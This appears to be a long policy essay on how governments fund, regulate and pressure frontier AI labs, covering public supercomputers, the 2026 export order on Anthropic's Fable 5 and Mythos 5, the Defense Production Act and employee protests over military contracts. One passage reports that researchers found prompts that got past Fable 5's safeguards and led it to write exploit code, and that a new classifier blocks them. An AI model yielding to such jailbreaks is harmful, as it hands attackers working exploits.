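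The European Commission has a larger plan to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and the host countries at least as much, so private investors could pay about two-thirds. In return for their share, governments would receive computing time that they could reserve for European researchers and companies, but the private owners would have strong influence over how the rest is used. Companies and consortia had submitted 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, which shows demand for subsidised computing but not how many would sign a contract.

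### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's main public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. It has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that can invest in British companies and help them get computing time. These sums matter to a start-up or a university, but they would pay for only a few days of the computing Anthropic has ordered for the coming year.

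British policy has also been unsteady. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not funded them. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city. A lab negotiating with the British government therefore has reason to give less weight to a public alternative, which the government may cancel in its next budget.

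Britain had more success by offering labs expert testing. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Anthropic gave the government's AI Safety Institute early access to a new Claude model that summer, and OpenAI later did the same. By then the institute had hired specialists and could draw on the security services' knowledge of weapons and hacking. The labs probably cooperated partly because the tests had become useful to them, but Britain still had no power to make them delay a release.

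### India and Sarvam

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion, over five years. The programme pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent chips from approved Indian suppliers, which had more than 38,000 chips on offer by late 2025. This let India expand computing capacity quickly without a long construction project, but private suppliers, not the government, own most of the machines.

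In April 2025 the Indian government picked Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a model for Indian languages. Sarvam received the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months and a subsidy of nearly 99 crore rupees (more than $11 million). The subsidy equaled over a quarter of what private investors had put into Sarvam's main funding round in 2023, a far larger share than any ministry has offered OpenAI. In return, the government asked Sarvam to develop the model in India and train it from scratch rather than adapt a foreign one.

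Sarvam's first release after its selection, Sarvam-M in May 2025, was adapted from a foreign model made by Mistral, and critics mocked its few downloads. In February 2026 the company presented two models that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). India had asked for a capable Indian model, not one that could compete with the best American ones, and it got one from a company that could not have found the same computing as cheaply elsewhere. The same conditions would interest a frontier lab much less.

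### China's funds and special shares

China's government has committed more money to its AI industry than the other governments have, through funds that mix central, local and commercial capital. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a separate AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also put a total of 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models.

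The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese venture investors, many of them state-backed, were using redemption clauses to make founders buy back shares when their companies failed to go public. A founder who must repay the investment has nearly the same obligations as a borrower. The clauses give funds leverage over founders, but they also discourage the slow, risky projects that public money is supposed to make possible.

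The state also holds special management shares, a Chinese kind of golden share. In 2021 a state-controlled company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. The purchase included the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The price was too small for a company of ByteDance's size to explain why it gave up a board seat. ByteDance agreed because it needs the Chinese government's permission to do almost anything.

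Even with that power, officials don't always get what they want. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in January 2025, was funded by a Chinese hedge fund, not the state. The Financial Times reported that August that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Chinese chips made by Huawei. Its engineers could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei staff in the office, so they trained the model on Nvidia chips and tried to use Huawei's to run it.

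### The argument over public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose that the American government own and operate parts of the AI supply chain, including computing, data and models, and regulate the private parts like public utilities. They argue that a government that buys everything from a few companies can become locked in and lose the knowledge it needs to judge its suppliers. Those companies also have business interests abroad that may conflict with national security.

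Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, published a critique on his blog. His objections are mostly practical. He argues that cloud companies build AI computers on a scale and at a speed that government purchasing cannot match, and that federal supercomputers already depend on private companies to design and build them. Lockwood worked for Microsoft, one of the companies that public AI would compete with, but he also had first-hand experience of public computing from an earlier job at an Energy Department computing centre.

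Governments can be much slower than private companies to acquire computing power. The Energy Department ordered El Capitan, its most powerful supercomputer, in 2019 and dedicated it in January 2025. Elon Musk's xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024. A public laboratory that took five years to buy a machine would start each project with old chips. The department has tried to move faster by sharing new machines with their suppliers. Under a $1 billion partnership with AMD announced in October 2025, companies provide two supercomputers and the capital, the department hosts them, and both sides share the computing time. This saves time, but it makes the public alternative depend on the companies it is supposed to replace.

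Sitaraman and Pascal are more persuasive about the value of in-house expertise. An agency that employs people who can train and test models will write better contracts and notice exaggerated claims, even if its own models are mediocre. Their warning about lock-in also looks reasonable after the Pentagon's trouble in replacing Claude. But the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, not to a public model. Competition among suppliers gave it much of the protection that Sitaraman and Pascal sought from public ownership, without the government paying to build its own system. That protection would disappear if all the labs refused the same contract clause.

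### How close public machines are to the frontier

A rough estimate of what public computers could train assumes that a government gives a whole machine to one model for three months and gets 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, which would be a good result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

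| Machine | AI chips | Three months' training compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 0.7 times |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 3 times |
| El Capitan, United States | About 44,500 | 6 times |
| Solstice, United States (planned) | 100,000 | About 30 times |

Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much computing to train as GPT-4. El Capitan could have supplied about a quarter of Grok 4's training compute in three months if the NNSA had stopped using it for nuclear weapons research. Solstice, which the Energy Department is planning with Nvidia and Oracle, could in theory supply as much computing as Grok 4 took, but by the time it runs at full size, the labs will be training on much larger systems. These comparisons also leave out the large amount of computing that labs use for failed experiments and for serving customers.

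Money is an even greater obstacle. The entire $5 billion federal commitment to the Genesis Mission would cover less than four weeks of the computing payments that Anthropic owes for the year from September 2026, and most of the programme is not meant to build a general rival to Claude. The best public model so far may be Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and training it took about a third of the computing used to train GPT-4. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the model, which is valuable to researchers, but the model is far behind the best commercial products.

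Public capacity is therefore too far behind to replace a frontier lab when a government needs the most capable model, for example to find software flaws before an enemy does. It is already a realistic fallback for routine work, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the larger one fits on a single high-end chip. An agency could run such a model on its own machines to summarise documents or search records, and OpenAI could not switch it off.

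This fallback costs little, and an agency could put it into daily use, which is worth more than a plan according to the bargaining theory. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which makes them awkward for classified work, and labs can keep their next models closed, as Mistral did in 2024. A government that wants to rely on open-weight models would have to keep paying someone to produce new ones. The NSF took a small step in that direction in August 2025, when it and Nvidia committed $152 million, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to develop open models for science.

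## Government powers that need no funding

A government without its own frontier model can still stop a lab from selling one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, and the company switched both off worldwide for more than two weeks. The department achieved this without buying shares, research or computers. This raises the question of what a government with such powers gains by funding labs.

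### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) explains that the order was voluntary and rejected a licensing system.

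Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' reporting in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

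Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use them. His order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its own foreign employees lost access too. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many companies have built Claude into internal tools that send it requests automatically. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) raises the problem that a foreign employee could use Fable 5 through such a tool without logging in to Claude. Anthropic's older models remained available.

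The two sides disagreed about the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he gave no details. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

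Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and also let their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use it. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

A technical fix and a set of promises ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models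 and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing time for government research.

The Commerce Department got concessions in 18 days, while the Pentagon's bans had failed to get Anthropic to accept two contract terms. But Commerce asked for things that Anthropic largely supported. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and on the day of the order it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair, statutory process. The episode shows that an order can speed up cooperation, but it is weak evidence that an order can make a lab abandon a principle.

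### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every country.

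A harder question for the government is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

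The government's best reply may be that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Giving those labs access would then be close to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Programmers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. The government has a stronger case over Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

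Some lawyers are more sympathetic. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that officials who fear a leak should stop it before examining the technical details. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it isn't evidence that Congress granted one covering remote access.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. A lawsuit by Anthropic would probably not have restored the models any sooner, since Judge Lin had taken 17 days to suspend the Pentagon's broadest measures after the company sued in March. The government can therefore win concessions with an order of doubtful legality if the lab needs its product back before a court can rule. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow, according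 to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It said that it had told officials who the partners were, that it planned a general release in the coming weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports.

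Reports differ on how much officials controlled the choice of customers. The Information reported that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, after two White House offices raised concerns (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). Wired described a looser arrangement in which OpenAI sends the government a list and receives feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

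OpenAI described a request, not an order, and said that complying was the best way to a wider release. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced the newest models of its competitor Anthropic off the market. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the security concerns, so it is unclear how much the Anthropic order influenced it. But a voluntary process is harder to refuse when the government has just shown that it can force a company to withdraw its models.

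### The pressure on Nvidia's board

In November 2026 the government influenced a company's choice of chief executive without any known legal order. Nvidia accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November, after he admitted an affair. On 17 November its chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

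Much of the government's role is on the record. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports the board's statement that information from government officials had convinced it Huang's return posed no national security risk. President Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Semafor cited unnamed sources for its report that Trump dialled into the board meeting, which he did not confirm. In Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, the Associated Press account of how Vice President JD Vance made Trump's case to the board relies on one unnamed person.

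No public evidence shows that anyone threatened Nvidia, and its directors had other reasons to change their minds. An open letter supporting Huang drew more than 200,000 signatures, and the share price rose 31% on the day Nvidia announced his return. Trump also likes to take credit, so he may have exaggerated his influence. But the government decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China, and under a rule from January 2026 it takes a share of the proceeds from some of those sales, according to Mint (2026). Directors would have known this without being told. Lawmakers have also raised questions about Trump's personal holding of Nvidia shares, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, which cites Reuters.

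### What the Defense Production Act allows

The government can also order companies to supply it under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs, and has renewed and amended it many times since.

| Power | What the government may do | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' | Demand access to an existing model or to computing time |
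| Allocations | Direct scarce materials, services and facilities | Send chips or data-centre capacity to defence projects |
| Industrial investment | Make purchases, loans and guarantees to expand production | Pay for factories that make chips or power equipment |
| Information | Require companies to report on their industry | Ask for safety-test results and details of large training runs |

Even the Defense Production Act relies partly on money. A company that receives a priority order still gets paid, and the act's investment power is a form of funding. President Biden used the act's power to collect information in a 2023 executive order that required reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

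Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without restrictions. The government's case would be strongest if it wanted an existing model on the terms other customers accept. Its case for demanding the same model without usage limits is more doubtful. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. But the department can order the supplier to accept anyway, and a court might then have to decide whether the act allows that.

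Ordering a lab to train a new model or remove refusals from an old one would be harder still. The rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), a former frontier-lab engineer argues that officials could not specify exactly what they were ordering, because nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence relates to the training that makes it refuse tasks. Some lawyers also think that forcing a developer to change what its model says could violate the First Amendment.

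The government could answer part of this by noting that Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, and describing a version with still fewer restrictions as a variation on an existing product. It could also point to March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with an experienced manufacturer and accepted a $489 million contract, so the case did not establish that the government can force an unwilling company to invent something.

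### The steel seizure case

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court set the main limit on taking over a company by presidential order. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither.

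Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since had more influence. He wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, so Truman's order fell into the weakest group. At the time, the Defense Production Act let the president take property, but Truman's lawyers had thought its procedures too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

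A president who seized OpenAI without a new law would probably lose for the same reason. The export order on Anthropic is different because Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports, and the dispute is about how far that power reaches. Congress could pass a law allowing a seizure, but the government would then have to pay just compensation, and OpenAI's November valuation alone is more than a sixth of annual federal spending.

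### Gradual control or full control

Writers who expect "soft nationalisation" think the government will get the control it wants without owning the labs. It can combine reporting rules, security requirements, limits on customers and priority access for its own agencies, each too small to count as a takeover. The Cairo Review describes three stages. The government first learns more about the labs through tests and reports. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it brings labs into classified work, directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

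By this account, formal nationalisation remains a last resort because smaller measures usually suffice and a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and patents. The events of June 2026 largely fit this account. Within four weeks, the government moved from a voluntary testing scheme to a licence requirement for one lab and influence over another's first customers. But it then lifted the licence requirement, and Biden's reporting rules had ended in 2025, so government control can also decrease.

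Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a larger government role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that AI far more capable than any human expert would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thinks a private company could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave decisions about it to a chief executive. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working at a secure site.

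Aschenbrenner thought this project might be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, formed through contracts that the labs accept more or less voluntarily. That is close to The Cairo Review's third stage. The two differ mainly on who would direct the research and whether a gradual process could keep up with the technology.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push the government towards full control:

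- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn of a major advance too late, or cannot test it themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough or combines such models with its military systems in a threatening way.

Mythos was an early example of a dangerous capability, and the government responded with temporary export controls. This suggests that such a capability doesn't automatically lead to a government takeover, but it is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's prediction, which concerns much more powerful systems.

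Full control might also destroy the lab that the government wants to control. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. A few senior researchers leave, the others work less hard, and investors and customers begin to worry. The government rescues the company with loans and guarantees, adds more rules, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its rivals.

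This scenario depends on researchers and customers having somewhere else to go. If the government took over every American lab at once, leaving would be harder. Researchers might also stay if they saw an emergency like the one behind the Manhattan Project, whose scientists accepted strict military control because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They probably would not stay if they thought the government was punishing a critic. The Cairo Review describes the same difficulty in China, where the state can compel a lab much more easily but still needs the lab's best engineers to want to work there.

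### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not rely on funding. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

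The companies had good reasons to sign the accord. It required little of them, improved their relations with a president who had shown he could disrupt their business, and might weaken the case for stricter laws. The government got a public promise that journalists and investors can check. If a company misleads customers about its safety controls, consumer-protection law may apply even though the accord has no penalties.

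The record of earlier voluntary commitments gives some idea of how well AI companies would keep new ones. Sixteen companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct. The average company earned slightly more than half of the possible points overall, and 17% for protecting model weights. The scores count only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more in private. An outside auditor could reveal such work, but only if the company gives the auditor enough access and publishes the findings.

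### What funding adds to command

Governments can get results much faster by giving orders than by providing funding. Lutnick's order took effect the day he sent it, while SpaceX needed six years to reach the International Space Station after NASA began paying it. But the order worked quickly only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. A lab cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

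Orders are easier to challenge in court than funding conditions. A lab that accepts public money agrees to its terms, so it has few grounds to challenge them unless they violate the Constitution or the government changes them later. An order needs a law that authorizes it, and Hegseth's order to military contractors had none. Threatening to sue protects a lab less when an interruption is expensive, as the export controls showed.

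Orders work best when officials want a lab to stop doing something or to supply a product it already has. They work less well for years of research on an uncertain problem, because officials can't easily tell whether researchers are doing their best. Officials will have this difficulty with the joint research for which Anthropic promised staff and computing time after the June order. A contract that pays for each result gives a lab a reason to keep trying.

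For a government with strong powers, the best reason to spend money is probably to get information. In June, officials acted on a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. They then needed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to examine the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extremely strong. A government that has already paid for such expertise can check a competitor's warning before it shuts down a product. It can also demand documents by law, but it needs skilled staff to understand them.

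An order to one lab also affects companies that never received it. Mayer Brown warns that any business offering AI through the cloud could face similar controls if the Commerce Department applies the same reasoning elsewhere. Foreign customers learned in June that an American official could cut them off from a model without notice. The Cairo Review expects this to make open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones. If enough foreign customers move to models that Washington can't switch off, the next US export order will have less effect. By contrast, grants and research contracts rarely drive customers away, and the defence studies described earlier found that public research spending led companies to spend more of their own money on research.

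## Employee dissent over government work

Researchers can quit even if a government orders their lab to supply a model. Few people know how to train frontier models, and those who do can usually find another job quickly, often at a competitor. If enough of them object to a government contract, the lab has to weigh the risk of losing them before signing it.

Labs compete hard for AI researchers. In summer 2025 Meta offered some researchers at other labs pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic didn't change its pay in response and lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". He was promoting his own company, but if his figures are roughly right, some researchers choose an employer partly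 for its values. Those researchers are probably also the most likely to leave over a contract they think is wrong.

### Exit, voice and bound negotiators

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). A complaint has more weight if the person making it could leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its strongest critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though they could send goods by lorry. The most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the state covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt little pressure to improve.

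Hirschman also discussed people who object but stay. During the Vietnam War, some American officials who opposed the war kept their posts, hoping to influence policy. Their colleagues got used to their objections and carried on as before. A threat to resign has little effect once nobody expects the person to leave.

Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator who cannot make a concession may do better than one who can, as long as the other side knows this. For example, union leaders sometimes raise their members' expectations before wage talks so that they would look incompetent if they accepted less. Robert Putnam applied the idea to international agreements in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). If only a few agreements would win approval at home, a negotiator may get better terms, but the talks are also more likely to fail. The negotiator may also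 sign an agreement and then be unable to get it approved.

A lab's managers are in a similar position if accepting a clause would make their best researchers resign.

### A disputed clause in the base example

In the earlier bargaining example, the ministry's fallback is 10, the lab's is 70 and the deal is worth 100. Suppose that 5 of the 100 comes from a clause that lets the ministry use the model for any lawful purpose. Suppose also that the clause would drive away staff whose loss would cost the lab 15. The deal is then worth 85 with the clause and 95 without it.

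| Terms | Value of the deal | Surplus | Government gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause, nobody objects | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Clause, staff leave | 85 | 5 | 12.5 | 72.5 |
| No clause | 95 | 15 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

The ministry does better by dropping the clause, so the staff get what they want. The lab ends up with slightly less than if nobody had objected, which seems to contradict Schelling, whose point applies when the two sides cannot adjust the price, for example because the ministry has a fixed budget of 80. If the lab accepted the clause at that price, losing staff would leave it with 65, which is less than its fallback of 70. The ministry can see that the lab will refuse, so it drops the clause and keeps 15. Managers who disliked the clause but would have accepted it for the money therefore avoid it because of their staff.

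The two sides' fallbacks add up to 80, so they cannot agree on a deal worth less than that. If the clause drove away staff worth 25 to the lab, the deal would be worth 75, and the lab could not sign at any price the ministry would pay. They could still agree without the clause, unless the ministry has also committed itself to requiring it, as Pete Hegseth did by ordering such a clause in every AI contract. If each side has ruled out the other's terms, the talks fail even though both would gain from a deal worth 95.

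This resembles the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. However, Amodei gave his own reasons for refusing, and no public evidence shows that he was mainly worried about resignations.

A rival lab willing to do the work weakens the dissenters. If its product is just as good and its staff don't object, it can accept the clause and charge as little as 70, which leaves the ministry with up to 30. The first lab cannot match that even without the clause, because it needs 70 of the 95 for itself. The ministry then gets its clause from the rival, and the dissenters have only kept their own employer out of the work. An inferior rival that raised the ministry's fallback from 10 to 20 would still reduce what the first lab gets for a deal without the clause from 77.5 to 72.5.

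Sanctions also weaken the dissenters by making refusal worse for the lab. In the earlier example, a sanction cut the lab's fallback to 40. The lab would then get 57.5 by accepting the clause and losing staff, but only 40 by refusing. To make the clause impossible to accept, the staff would have to threaten losses of more than 50, compared with 20 before the sanction.

### Contracts that companies ended

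In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. The following spring, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. A week later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security approvals.

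The Pentagon found other suppliers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage. Palantir's Maven software now helps troops identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Google had told its staff in 2018 that its part was worth $9 million. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but at most delayed the Pentagon.

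Microsoft went further in September 2025, when it cut off Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, from certain storage and AI services the unit was already using. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported that August that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had investigated and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

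Microsoft employees had campaigned against this work for more than a year. In August the company dismissed four of them after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. When Smith announced the decision in September, he credited the Guardian's reporting, not the protests. The employees kept the issue in public view, but journalists supplied the evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's terms. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued even though the campaign helped to change Microsoft's contract.

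### Dismissals and a withdrawn pledge

Other campaigns won no concessions. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract worth about $480 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

Google was much less tolerant of protest in 2024 than it had been in 2018. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The contract continued. In May, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts,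 but it did not.

The dismissals made organising riskier, but they also publicised the contract. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, first learned of Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters. She later helped organise protests.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In the terms used earlier, the employees of 2018 had won a concession without a control right. The pledge was a company policy and gave them no contractual right, so Google could change it without asking them.

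### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic while negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Almost 400 of the first 450 came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and the total later approached 1,000.

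The signatories understood the problem of the willing rival, writing that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they argued (quoted in Reece 2026). If every lab refused, the ministry in the example would keep its fallback of 10. But each lab would be tempted to take the contract the others had turned down, and the signatories could not commit their employers to refusing.

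The joint refusal was also incomplete from the start, because xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI followed on 27 February, hours after Sam Altman told employees at a meeting that a deal was emerging.

More than 100 Google AI employees asked chief scientist Jeff Dean for the same two limits Anthropic had set, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed parallel letters. A separate open letter from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice opposes AI for "violence, surveillance, or mass deportation" and asks for groups of non-managers with a real say in how Amazon uses AI. Amazon and Microsoft signed agreements for the Pentagon's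 classified networks that spring.

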